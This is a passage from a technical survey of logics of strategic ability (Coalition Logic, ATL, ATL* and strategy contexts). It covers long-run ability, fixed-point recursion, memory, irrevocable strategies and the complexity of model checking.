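Coalition Logic can express much of this by nesting operators. In the junction game, ⟨1⟩goal is false at start, because the next state is always left or right. But ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩goal is true there, because whatever the players do first, agent 1 can then reach goal by choosing l at left or r at right. The inner operator is evaluated after agent 2 has moved, so the nested formula correctly describes an ability to respond to another agent.

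In general, ⟨C⟩⟨C⟩p means that C can make p true after exactly two moves. The formula p ∨ ⟨C⟩(p ∨ ⟨C⟩p) means that C can make p true within two moves, and longer formulas of this form cover any fixed number of moves.

For any given finite model, some formula of this form covers enough moves. The set of states from which C can guarantee p within k + 1 moves contains the set for k moves and depends only on that set, so if one extra move adds no new state, further moves will not add any either. In a model with n states, the sets must stop growing before n moves. In the rocket example, workers 1 and 3 can get the cargo to Paris from all twelve states, and six moves are always enough. A similar argument works for keeping something true forever, except that the sets shrink.

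In a game with n states where the players take turns and play stays at the goal once it arrives, n nested next-step operators express that player 1 can reach the goal. Jamroga uses this as part of a proof about model checking, which means deciding whether a given formula is true in a given model. The proof shows that model checking for Coalition Logic belongs to the same complexity class as for ATL, even though ATL has long-run operators.

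Coalition Logic can describe long-run abilities in any given finite model. The objection is that the formula required depends on the size of the model. In the carriage example, robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever wherever ¬pos1 is true, so ¬pos1 picks out the right states without any modal operators. But ¬pos1 does not mean that robot 1 has this ability, and it would pick out the wrong states if robot 2 were stronger.

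The dependence on size matters in practice because, as Jamroga notes, designers may write down the properties they want before they build a model. They may not know then how many states the system will have. Even when they do, the number can be enormous, since a system with thirty on-off switches can have more than a billion states.

If there are infinitely many states, even an infinite list of nested formulas may not be enough. Suppose that agent 1 names a number m at the start, and p becomes true m moves later. For every n, the formula "agent 1 can keep p false for n moves" is true, because agent 1 can name a number larger than n. But agent 1 cannot keep p false forever, because p eventually becomes true whatever number agent 1 names.

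### Treating a whole strategy as one move

A defender of the next-step operator could reply that the models describe moves in too much detail. Game theorists often turn a game with many moves into a game with only one, in which each player chooses a complete strategy and the combination of strategies fixes the final outcome. In the junction game, agent 1's strategy specifies an action for left and an action for right (agent 1's action at start makes no difference), while agent 2 only decides which way play goes:

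| Agent 1's strategy | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| l at left, l at right | goal | fail |
| l at left, r at right | goal | goal |
| r at left, l at right | fail | fail |
| r at left, r at right | fail | goal |

If we treat this table as a single move from start, we don't need a long-run operator, because the strategy in the second row always leads to goal and so ⟨1⟩goal is true at start.

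Pauly proves that the reply is formally sound for games that always end. The one-move game gives every coalition the same power over the final outcome as the original game, so the axioms of Coalition Logic also hold for this overall power.

However, the one-move version leaves out what agents can do midway. In the original game, ⟨∅⟩(⟨1⟩goal ∧ ⟨1⟩fail) is true at start. This means that whatever happens first, agent 1 can then bring about goal and can also bring about fail. In the one-move game this formula is false, because the next state is already goal or fail, and play never leaves either. The table would be the same if both agents had to submit sealed instructions at the start and agent 1 could not reconsider later.

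One could restore these midway abilities by attaching a one-move game to every state of the original model. But the formulas would then need one operator for individual moves and another for whole strategies, which the reply was supposed to avoid.

The reply also requires that play ends. The carriage has no final position, so each outcome of a one-move version would have to be an infinite sequence of positions. To express that the carriage never reaches position 1, we would need either temporal operators or an atomic proposition "never at position 1", which would keep the language simple only by leaving the temporal claim unanalyzed inside it.

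Comparing games only by what each coalition can force loses even more information. Pauly gives two games in which each coalition has the same power over the outcome in one game as in the other. Player 1 has a strategy that guarantees a in both games, but only one game gives player 1 a separate strategy that guarantees "a or c" and leaves both outcomes possible. The extra strategy does not change what player 1 can force, because a player who can guarantee a can already guarantee "a or c". But a player who prefers c to a might well want it.

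### Pauly's operators for longer-run power

Pauly did not rely on this reply, and extended Coalition Logic with notions of longer-run power instead. In the models of the 2001 article, play may end in a terminal state, where nobody has any further moves. Pauly distinguishes the following powers:

- C is globally effective for X if C can keep play within the set of states X throughout.
- C is partially effective for X if C can guarantee that play ends in X if it ends at all.
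- C is totally effective for X if C can guarantee that play ends, and that it ends in X.

Partial and total effectivity together make up what Pauly calls terminal effectivity. They generalise a distinction Dijkstra studied between a computer program that gives the right result if it stops and one that is also certain to stop.

Pauly illustrates the differences with a political body of six members. A committee of members 2, 3 and 4 decides by majority which of two versions of a law to propose. All six members then vote on the proposal, and member 1, who chairs the body, breaks ties. If the members reject the proposal, the committee proposes the same version again or the other one, and this can go on forever.

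Members 1, 2 and 3 have a majority on the committee, and they control the full vote because the chair breaks ties. This makes them totally effective for either version, but passing one takes two moves, so at the start they have no next-step ability to pass it. They can also keep the process going forever. Members 1, 4 and 5 control the full vote but not the committee. They can block every proposal, and they can make sure that some version passes, but not that it is version 1.

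Members 2, 3 and 4 control the committee but not the full vote. They can guarantee that no other version ever passes by always proposing version 1, but they cannot guarantee that version 1 passes. So they are only partially effective for version 1. Pauly presents this as a power that members 1, 4 and 5 lack, but by Pauly's definition they have it too, since they can approve version 1 whenever the committee proposes it and reject version 2. Any coalition that can prevent a decision forever is partially effective for every outcome, so partial effectivity alone can be a very weak power.

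The article expresses these powers by adding the formula [C\*]φ, which means that C can maintain φ throughout. Pauly's thesis of the same year uses the same symbol for the ability to bring about φ at some time in the future. The two meanings correspond roughly to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ in ATL.

When agents move at the same time, the ability to achieve something and the ability to maintain something need separate operators. In that case, C's ability to eventually bring about φ cannot be defined as the other agents' inability to keep φ false forever. Pauly uses a definition of this kind for total effectivity, but only for games where, at every stage, either a coalition can force a result or the others can prevent it. This condition holds for the six-member body, where one side or the other controls each vote, and for games where players take turns. It fails for a single round of matching pennies,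 where neither player can guarantee a win.

The ability to maintain something also obeys different laws from next-step ability. Pauly shows that N-maximality, the principle that all agents together can maintain whatever is not bound to remain false, fails for maintenance. The counterexample is a game with one player, whose only possible move is from s to the terminal state t. "Play is at t" is not bound to remain false, because play will reach t. But the player cannot keep it true throughout, because play starts at s.

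## Plans, strategies and ability in the long run

An agent whose goal is several moves away could follow a plan, choosing all its actions in advance and carrying them out in order. In the junction game, the strategy "l at left, r at right" always leads agent 1 to goal, as we have seen, but no plan does, because agent 1 would have to fix its second action without knowing which way agent 2 will go.

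Agents 1 and 2 together need only a plan in which agent 2 starts with l and agent 1 follows with l. A plan is also enough whenever all the agents pursue a goal together. Once every agent has a strategy, only one course of events can follow, so the agents could list their actions in advance and follow the list.

A plan can also be enough when outsiders act, as long as they cannot change what the coalition needs to do next. In the rocket example, workers 1 and 3 can fix their six moves in advance, because nothing worker 2 does during those moves affects where the rocket or the cargo is. But robot 1 needs a strategy to keep the carriage away from position 1, because whether it should push or wait depends on the carriage's position, which robot 2 affects.

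Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015) use "plan" and "strategy" differently. In *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, they describe a strategy as a "conditional plan" that prescribes an action for every situation that may arise.

### Singh's two definitions of ability

The computer scientist Munindar Singh began studying know-how in the late 1980s, around the time of Brown's logic of ability and the first work on STIT. Singh's book chapter *Know-How* starts with what an agent has the power to do, leaving aside whether the agent knows enough to choose the right actions.

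Singh's first definition is for agents that simply react to their circumstances. It uses finite trees of actions. A tree consists of a first action and a set of smaller trees, one of which the agent picks once the first action is over. Whether an agent can achieve p with a given tree depends on its size:

- With the empty tree, the agent can achieve p only if p is already true.
- With a single action, the agent can achieve p if the action is available and p becomes true whenever the agent performs it.
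- With a larger tree, the agent can achieve p if the first action is available and, whatever else happens meanwhile, the agent can then achieve p with one of the smaller trees.

An agent has the ability to achieve p if it can achieve p with some tree. Singh gives the example of a sailor who heads straight for the equator and then sets the sails according to the wind. The sailor can reach the destination if, whatever the wind, some setting of the sails will work. In the junction game, a suitable tree for agent 1 starts with l and continues with a choice between l and r.

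The second definition is relative to a strategy, by which Singh means a small program. Its basic instruction is do(q), which means "achieve q" without specifying how. Programs can combine such instructions in sequence, with "if … then … else" and with "while". For example, agent 1 could follow the program "do(left or right), then do(goal)". An agent can achieve p relative to a program if there is a tree that carries out the current instruction and, after following it, the agent either has achieved p or can achieve p relative to the rest of the program.

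Singh proves that the two definitions ascribe the same abilities. If an agent can achieve p with a tree, it can also achieve p with the one-line program do(p). Conversely, a program unfolds into a finite series of do instructions, and joining the trees for these instructions gives one tree for the whole program. In a later survey, also called *Know-How*, Singh writes that strategies help designers organise the capabilities that agents already have, but do not give agents any special capability.

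On both definitions, everybody is able to make Halley's comet return, assuming that it will return anyway. Singh therefore also defines "proper ability", which excludes whatever is inevitable or already true. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it has an odd consequence. If someone is properly able to become properly able to achieve p, they are not yet properly able to achieve p, because nobody is properly able to bring about what is already the case. With the more permissive notion, whoever can become able to achieve p can already achieve it. Singh keeps both notions but finds the permissive one easier to work with. ATL is permissive in the same way.

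### The truth clauses of ATL

In ATL, a strategy is a function rather than a tree or a program. A memoryless strategy assigns to each state an action available to the agent there. A perfect-recall strategy assigns to each finite sequence of states, called a history, an action available in its last state. *Tableau-based decision procedures for logics of strategic ability in multiagent systems* (Goranko and Shkatov, 2018) also defines intermediate strategies, which depend on a fixed number of the most recent states.

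Suppose coalition C follows a joint strategy s_C from state q. The set of outcome paths, out(q, s_C), contains every infinite sequence of states q₀, q₁, q₂, … that starts with q₀ = q and in which each state can follow from the one before when C acts as s_C prescribes. The other agents may choose any available actions at every step and need not follow a strategy. If agent 1 follows "l at left, r at right" in the junction game, there are two outcome paths from start, one through left and one through right, and both then stay in goal forever.

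The truth clauses all have the same beginning. The formula is true at q if C has a joint strategy s_C such that, on every path in out(q, s_C):

- for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, φ is true at q₁;
- for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ, φ is true at every state, including q itself;
- for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ), ψ is true at some state qᵢ, and φ is true at all the states before qᵢ.

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ is short for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(⊤ U φ). Only the first action of a strategy matters for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ, so this formula means the same as ⟨C⟩φ. Coalition Logic is therefore the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X.

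In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a strategy operator. ATL\* lifts this restriction, so that one strategy can serve a complex condition. Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, give the example of a smart contract through which Anna and Brita exchange two assets without trusting each other. Anna would like the formula

⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩G(both assets deposited → F assets swapped)

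to be true. It means that Anna has a strategy which ensures that, whenever both assets are in, the swap eventually takes place, whatever Brita does. The closest ATL formula has ⟨⟨Anna⟩⟩F in place of F. It requires only that Anna can always still bring about the swap after the deposits, perhaps by changing to a different strategy.

ATL\* evaluates temporal conditions on whole paths. For instance, Gγ is true on a path if γ is true on the path and on whatever remains after removing any number of states from its beginning. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at a state q if C has a joint strategy s_C such that γ is true on every path in out(q, s_C).

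### Long-run ability as a recursion

Strategies are complicated objects, since a perfect-recall strategy has to cover infinitely many histories. But for the conditions that ATL can express, we can work out who has a strategy without looking at strategies at all. For F, this rests on the equivalence

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ.

In words, C can eventually make φ true if and only if φ is true now or C can move so that, whatever the others do, C can eventually make φ true from the next state.

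From left to right, suppose that C has a strategy that eventually makes φ true, and φ is not true yet. The strategy starts with some joint action, and whichever state comes next, the rest of the strategy will still make φ true. From right to left, suppose that C has a joint action after which it can always eventually make φ true. Then C has a strategy for eventually making φ true, which is to perform this action, see which state comes next and follow a successful strategy for that state.

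The equivalence alone does not determine where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ is true, because it can have more than one solution when read as an equation for an unknown set Z of states. A solution must contain exactly the states where φ is true and those from which C can ensure that the next state is in Z. For agent 1 and goal in the junction game, the set {start, left, right, goal} is a solution, but so is the set of all five states. The larger set can include fail, where goal is false, because play stays at fail and the next state is therefore also in the set. Under this solution, agent 1 would count as able to reach goal from fail, even though play never leaves fail. The correct solution is the least one, which contains only the states that are in every solution.

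We can find the least solution by starting with the states where φ is true and repeatedly adding all the states from which C can force play into the set:

| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goal | goal is already true |
| 1 | left, right | agent 1 can move to goal, with l at left and r at right |
| 2 | start | both possible next states are in the set |
| 3 | none | from fail, play can only stay at fail |

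So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F goal is true everywhere except at fail. For agent 2, the process stops after round 0, because agent 2 has no influence at left or right. The basic operation finds the states from which a coalition can force play into a given set in one move. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby write in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that control theorists call these states the "controllable predecessors" of the set, and that computing them is the crucial part of model checking for ATL.

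The process also produces a strategy. Whenever we add a state, we record a joint action for C that forces play into the earlier set. If C always performs the action recorded for the current state, each step moves play to a state from an earlier round until φ is true.

It misses no abilities either. At any state that is never added, φ is false, and the other agents can respond to every joint action of C in a way that leads to a state that is also never added. They can do this at every step, so any strategy for C, even one with perfect recall, allows a path on which φ is never true.

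In a finite model the process must end, but in an infinite model finitely many rounds may not be enough. In the earlier game, where agent 1 names a number m at the start and p becomes true m moves later, agent 2 can eventually make p true just by waiting. Yet no finite round adds the starting state for agent 2, because the wait can be arbitrarily long. The starting state does belong to the least solution, but we reach it only in a further round, after infinitely many others. Goranko and Jamroga (2012), in *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games*, state without restriction that the finite rounds together give the least solution. Their proof takes the largest number of rounds needed from any possible next state, but this game has no such maximum. Singh's finite trees avoid the problem because Singh's later survey allows only finitely many continuations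 at each moment.

The equation for maintaining something is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨C⟩⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ.

Here we want the greatest solution, because the least is always the empty set. We find it by starting with all the states where φ is true and repeatedly removing those from which C cannot keep play inside the remaining set. An agent who maintains φ never finishes, so it only needs to have a suitable next move at every step, whereas an agent who has to achieve φ must eventually reach a state where φ is true.

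The least and greatest solutions of the equation Z ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨C⟩Z) are both useful. The least solution is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ). The greatest solution contains the states from which C can keep φ true until ψ is true, or forever if ψ never becomes true. Temporal logicians call this condition "weak until".

Suppose that a guard can keep a gate shut unless an alarm goes off, in which case the gate opens automatically, and that only other people can set off the alarm. The guard can guarantee that the gate stays shut either until an alarm goes off or forever. But, as in Kenny's card puzzle, the guard cannot guarantee either outcome on its own.

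Older temporal logics do not need a separate operator for weak until, because one can express it by combining "until" and "always". Laroussinie and colleagues prove that ATL with only X, G and U cannot express the ability to ensure a weak until. They therefore recommend adding an operator for it, which does not make model checking any harder.

### How much recursion recovers

The previous section showed that no single formula of Coalition Logic expresses a long-run ability in all models. The equations show that, at least for ATL, Coalition Logic lacks a way to apply next-step ability repeatedly without a fixed limit, rather than a stronger notion of ability. Adding operators for the least and greatest solutions of equations gives the alternating mu-calculus, which can define every operator of ATL. This assumes that all agents know the present state. Goranko and Jamroga point out that the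 usual equations fail when agents have hidden information.

Goranko and Jamroga credit Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman with a proof that even the "alternation-free" part of the recursive language is strictly more expressive than ATL. In this part, least and greatest solutions cannot depend on each other. For example, it can express weak until as the greatest solution of a single equation, while ATL cannot express weak until.

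But according to Goranko and Jamroga, the alternation-free part cannot define everything in ATL\*. The difficulty comes from conditions such as GFp, "p is true infinitely often". Bulling and colleagues give the example of a prisoner, Frank, who can walk back and forth between a rear exit and a front exit. The formula ⟨⟨Frank⟩⟩GF rear is true at both exits, because Frank can keep walking between them and so be at the rear exit infinitely often.

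Laroussinie and colleagues give a recursive definition of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩GFp that has a least solution inside a greatest one. It corresponds to the following procedure:

1. Let Y be the set of all states.
2. Find all the states from which C can reach a state where p is true and from which C can force the next state to be in Y. This requires a least solution.
3. Replace Y with the set found in step 2, and repeat until Y no longer changes.

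In the prison, the first pass removes the states where Frank has escaped or been caught, since he can no longer get to the rear exit from there. The second pass changes nothing, and the two exits remain. Step 2 depends on the current Y, so we must recompute the inner solution on each pass. Next-step ability and recursion are enough for this condition too.

The equations also lead to axioms. Goranko and van Drimmelen (2006), in *Complete axiomatization and decidability of the Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, gave a complete axiom system for ATL. It takes the axioms for a single step from Coalition Logic and adds two for G and two for U. One of each pair is the equation, and the other selects the right solution. For G, the second axiom amounts to

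⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → (φ ∧ ⟨C⟩θ)) → (θ → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ).

Suppose that, at every state that play can reach, θ implies that φ is true and that C can make θ true at the next step. Then wherever θ is true, C can keep φ true forever. In the carriage example, let both θ and φ be "the carriage is not at position 1". Whenever this is true, robot 1 can keep it true for one more step so, by the axiom, robot 1 can keep it true forever. People usually prove that a system stays safe in the same way, by finding a condition that guarantees safety and that they can always preserve for another step.

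### When memory matters

The strategies we read off from the recursion are memoryless, because they assign one joint action to each state. We have also seen that even a strategy with perfect recall cannot succeed from a state that the process leaves out. The same is true of G and U. So the same ATL formulas are true whether we allow agents strategies with perfect recall or only memoryless ones.

Memory can still help against a particular opponent. Suppose Frank is at the rear exit, and Charlie warns the guard the first time Frank appears at either exit. After that, Charlie keeps quiet at the rear exit but still warns the guard at the front. Frank can escape by walking to the front exit, coming back and only then giving the password. With a memoryless strategy, he would have to do the same thing on every visit to the rear exit, so he would either give the password too early or never give it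 there. But to have an ability in ATL, Frank needs a strategy that works against every possible Charlie, including one who always warns the guards, and no amount of memory would guarantee an escape from that Charlie.

In ATL\*, memory can make a difference even without opponents. Consider a game with one agent and three states (middle, a and b). From middle, the agent can go to a or b, and from either of these it can only return to middle. The proposition p is true only at a, and q only at b. At middle, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(Fp ∧ Fq) is false if the agent's strategy must be memoryless, but true if the agent can remember one earlier state. A memoryless strategy takes the agent from middle to a every time or to b every time, so it never visits both. An agent that remembers one earlier state can visit both by going to b if it has just come from a, and to a otherwise.

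There is an ATL formula that expresses the same ability for agents with perfect recall:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩F((p ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fq) ∨ (q ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp)).

It means the agent can get to a place where one of the two propositions is true and from which it can get to the other. This is true at middle even with only memoryless strategies, since one leads from middle to a and another from a to b. The second strategy operator lets the agent choose a new strategy at a, so the agent doesn't need to remember that it has been there. Laroussinie and colleagues report that a similar translation is possible whenever an ATL\* formula combines temporal conditions only with "and", "or" and "not", provided that ATL includes the dual of "until", which also gives it weak until. The translation may make the formula much longer.

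Goranko and Jamroga show how much memory can add when the two robots at the carriage cooperate. Together, the robots can choose any next position at every step, so with perfect recall they can produce any sequence of positions. If their strategies are memoryless, each position always has the same successor, so the carriage soon enters a cycle or stops. From any given starting position, they can then produce only eleven different sequences. For example, they cannot hold the carriage at 0 for one move and then send it to 1.

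### Joining forces over time

By superadditivity, if agent 1 can make p true at the next step and agent 2 can make q true at the next step, together they can make p ∧ q true there. The corresponding principle for F would be

(⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩Fq) → ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F(p ∧ q),

and it fails. At the start of the junction game, agent 1 can eventually make goal true, and agent 2 can make left true. The two can do both, since agent 2 can choose l and agent 1 can then move on to goal. But left and goal are never true at the same time.

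Superadditivity does not disappear, but it applies to paths instead of states. Goranko and Jamroga describe what a coalition can do in the long run by the sets of paths to which it can confine the future. If two coalitions have no common member, they can both follow their strategies at once, and the course of events must then lie in both sets. So the correct principle is

(⟨⟨1⟩⟩Fp ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩Fq) → ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(Fp ∧ Fq).

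The difference does not arise for a single step, because there is only one next state at which p and q could both be true. Nor does it arise for maintenance, because if agent 1 can keep p true forever and agent 2 can keep q true forever, together they can keep both true forever. Only one of the agents needs to be able to maintain its result. If agent 1 can eventually make p true and agent 2 can keep q true throughout, together they can make both true at some moment.

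Timing also matters. Suppose two people can each open one lock of a safe at a time they choose. They can make sure that each lock is open at some time, but the safe opens only when both locks are open at once. To get in, at least one of them must be able to keep a lock open, or the two must be able to choose the same moment.

### What it costs to check an ability

Galimullin and colleagues summarise the cost of model checking. For agents with full information, it is as follows:

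| Logic | Memoryless strategies | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ATL | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ATL\* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

For ATL, the procedure from the junction game takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For ATL\* with perfect recall, the time can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. According to Laroussinie and colleagues, most of this growth comes from the formula rather than the model, so a short ATL\* formula may still be manageable. They also show that adding operators for "infinitely often" and "from some time on, always" to ATL does not change the complexity of model checking, so anyone who needs only a little more than ATL can avoid much of the extra time.

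The figure for ATL assumes that the model lists the result of every combination of actions, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Laroussinie and colleagues therefore also consider compact models, which describe the transitions by logical conditions on the agents' actions. In these models, even a single step is hard. To find out whether C can force play into a given set, one has to decide whether C has a joint action that works against every response, and there may be too many combinations to check in reasonable time. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class above NP. Model checking for ATL as a whole needs a polynomial number of such decisions and is complete for the next class up, Δ₃ᴾ.

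Jamroga and Dix had earlier placed the whole problem in Σ₂ᴾ. Laroussinie and colleagues traced an error in that result to the treatment of negation. The algorithm in effect relied on the other agents having a strategy for "not φ" whenever C has no strategy for φ. This does not hold in matching pennies, and the original result is correct only for formulas without negation.

Before building a system, a designer might check that its requirements are consistent by testing whether the formula expressing them is true in any model. For ATL, this test takes exponential time in the worst case, compared with polynomial memory for Coalition Logic. Goranko and Shkatov developed a procedure that stays within this limit and builds a model whenever one exists. An older method starts by constructing every maximal consistent set of relevant formulas, so it takes exponential time on every input. Their procedure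 constructs only what the formula requires, and they expect it to be much faster on average.

### Finding strategies that agents can use

Someone who has to control a system usually wants to know whether a strategy exists and what it is. In ATL with full information, the recursion gives a strategy as a table with one entry per state, which may be too long for a person to follow. Recent work has looked for strategies that are easier to use.

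*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses NatATL, a variant of ATL in which a strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition is true, do that". The agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. For agent 1 in the junction game, "if left, do l; otherwise, do r" is enough. The formulas limit the total complexity of the conditions in a coalition's rules. This makes strategies harder to find, because the number of candidate lists grows exponentially with the permitted complexity and existing methods go through them one by one.

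Aruta and colleagues instead have a language model, Qwen3-32B, suggest a strategy, which a model checker accepts or rejects. They tested this on a new collection of 4,211 problems, some deliberately unsolvable, and report an accuracy of 92%. The largest problems had 50 states or coalitions of 11 agents. Any strategy that the model checker accepts is certain to work. A failure to find a strategy is weaker evidence that none exists, because the language model may have missed one.

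*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that generates plans for agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Programmers usually write such plans by hand. ATLantis takes the agents' goal as an ATL formula, uses a model checker to find strategies for it and converts these into plans. Each plan is a series of actions with a condition that determines when the agent may adopt it.

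In the test game, two agents start at random positions on a small grid and have to mine a treasure together. No one else acts in this game, so a fixed series of actions is enough for any pair of starting positions, as it is for agents 1 and 2 in the junction game. The plans include conditions because the agents do not know in advance where they will start, and at first each sees only its own row and column. The agents mined the treasure using the generated plans.

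## Committing to a strategy

In the ATL version of Anna's contract, Anna may change strategies after the deposits. ATL allows this whenever one ability claim occurs inside another, because we evaluate the inner claim as though nobody had chosen a strategy yet.

Take one agent, a, and two states. At q₀, where p is false, a can stay or go to q₁. At q₁, p is true and play stays there forever. Now consider this formula at q₀:

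⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(¬p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp).

It means that a has a strategy that keeps p false forever and always leaves a able to make p true at the next step. In ATL this is true, because a can always stay. Play then never leaves q₀, where p is false and where a could go to q₁. But a could go only by abandoning the strategy. If a must keep to its first strategy, the formula is false. A strategy that always stays never makes p true, and a strategy that goes at some point makes ¬p false from then on. (The ¬p matters here. Even an agent who must keep to its strategy can satisfy ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp, by going to q₁ at once.)

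Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, call the strategies of ATL revocable and contrast them with irrevocable ones. In their example, an agent wants to be able to use a shared resource whenever she needs it. In ATL, she has a strategy for this, but the strategy is never to use the resource, because using it once ends her access. They do not think ATL is wrong about such cases. They compare a revocable strategy to an intention, which the agent may drop, and an irrevocable one to a commitment.

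The revocable reading fits claims about keeping an option open. A tenant with a monthly lease can stay in a flat and remain free to leave, even if the tenant never leaves. The irrevocable reading fits cases where someone fixes behaviour in advance, for instance by installing a controller in a machine or announcing a policy. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, give the example of Charlie, who can enable Alice and Bob to marry by becoming the local registrar and granting every request from his friends. In ATL, Alice and Bob would need a strategy that works whatever Charlie does, even if he refuses, although the claim assumes he has chosen to help.

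"She can always achieve p" is also ambiguous between what Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil (2013), in *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic*, describe as one-shot and sustainable capability. The owner of a fire extinguisher can use it at any time, but only once, whereas a light switch can be used repeatedly. To express sustainable capability, they let a later strategy refine an earlier one by settling choices that the earlier one left open, which requires models in which an agent's choice can be incomplete. They show that in deterministic models no agent can have sustainable control over p, meaning a lasting power to decide at each step whether p will be true next.

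### Irrevocable strategies

Ågotnes and colleagues keep the formulas of ATL but change how we evaluate them. Once the members of C have chosen a strategy, we delete all their other actions from the model and evaluate the goal in the reduced model. In the example, the strategy of always staying leaves agent a with only one action at q₀, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp becomes false there.

Since the members of C have no choices left, mentioning them in an inner claim makes no difference. For example, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ is equivalent to ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Xφ.

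Some familiar laws fail, including N-maximality, the law that all agents together can make φ true next if φ is not bound to be false next. For example, let φ be "all agents together can make p true next, and they can also make p false next". This may well be true at some possible next state, but the agents cannot commit to a joint strategy that makes it true, because their commitment leaves only one course of events. In *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005) describe the same effect for an agent who is about to have a free choice between living and dying, but loses that choice by committing to either. They compare this to game theory, where players can settle on their strategies before play begins.

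Memory also matters when agents commit to their strategies, although it makes no difference to ATL formulas when strategies are revocable. An example is the second formula in the table, which means that a can wait for one step and then go.

| Formula at q₀ | ATL | Irrevocable, memoryless | Irrevocable, perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(¬p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp) | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(¬p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xp) | true | false | true |

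To wait and then go, agent a must act differently on two visits to q₀. In ATL, agent a can do this with two memoryless strategies, one for each operator. An agent who keeps a single strategy must remember whether it has already waited.

Irrevocable strategies can also distinguish states that are otherwise alike. Suppose that agent 2 enters one of two rooms, and agent 1 then decides whether p becomes true. The same propositions are true and agent 1 has the same options in both rooms. Agent 1 can commit to making p true if agent 2 has entered the first room and false otherwise, which gives agent 2 control over p. If we merge the two rooms into one, every ATL formula keeps its truth value, but agent 1 can no longer give agent 2 this control, because agent 2 has no choice of room for agent 1 to respond to.

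Model checking becomes harder too. In ATL, we can find all the states where an inner claim is true and then treat the claim as an atomic proposition. This does not work with irrevocable strategies, because the truth of the inner claim depends on the outer strategy. For memoryless strategies, Ågotnes and colleagues prove that model checking is NP-hard and in Δ₂ᴾ, a class slightly above NP. A note now at the top of their paper restricts these results to formulas that negate only atomic propositions.

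### Strategies as context

One agent's commitment can also change what others can do. Van der Hoek and colleagues add an operator for "if agent i were committed to strategy σ, then φ". In their version of the rocket example, worker 2 can also fly the rocket, the rocket and the cargo are in London, and the tank is empty. Workers 2 and 3 cannot guarantee that the cargo gets to Paris, because worker 1 can unload whenever worker 3 loads. They could guarantee it if worker 1 were committed to doing nothing.

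This operator deletes transitions from the model, so the commitment is irrevocable, as *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) points out. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and record the strategies in force separately, in a strategy context. Brihaye and colleagues did this in 2009 with ATLsc ("ATL with strategy contexts"). When a coalition chooses a strategy in ATLsc, its members replace their earlier strategies, while all other agents' strategies stay in force. A second operator releases agents from their strategies without giving them new ones.

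Suppose a missile fires only if Alice and Bob both press a button at the same time. In ATLsc, Alice has a strategy that makes Bob able to fire the missile, which is to keep pressing. In ATL this is false, because we forget Alice's strategy when we ask what Bob can do. However, agents in ATLsc can still change their own strategies. Alice and Bob can hold their fire forever and always remain able to fire, just as agent a can always stay at q₀ and remain able to go.

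When an agent chooses a strategy twice, ATLsc uses the newer one, while the logic of irrevocable strategies keeps the older one. Bulling and colleagues show how to translate the logic of irrevocable strategies into ATLsc by removing agents who have already committed from each inner coalition. They also prove that ATLsc can distinguish models that the other logic cannot.

It then matters whose strategies remain in force while we evaluate a goal. Troquard and Walther, in *ATL with contexts*, define three versions of "C can ensure φ", in which the strategies of all agents, of C alone or of nobody remain in force. The versions agree if φ is an ordinary temporal condition, but can differ if φ contains further claims about strategies. Only the version in which nobody's strategies remain in force keeps the usual laws of ATL in the richer language.

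Model checking ATLsc can take a lot of computation. Laroussinie and Markey (2013), in *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts*, explain how it works. A strategy with perfect recall assigns an action to each history, so we can record it by labelling the tree of all possible histories with the names of actions. "There is a strategy" then becomes "there is a way to label the tree", and an existing logic with quantifiers over labels provides a decision procedure. The procedure takes non-elementary time, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials is enough for all formulas. Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, show that model checking formulas with k nested strategy quantifiers is complete for k-fold exponential time.

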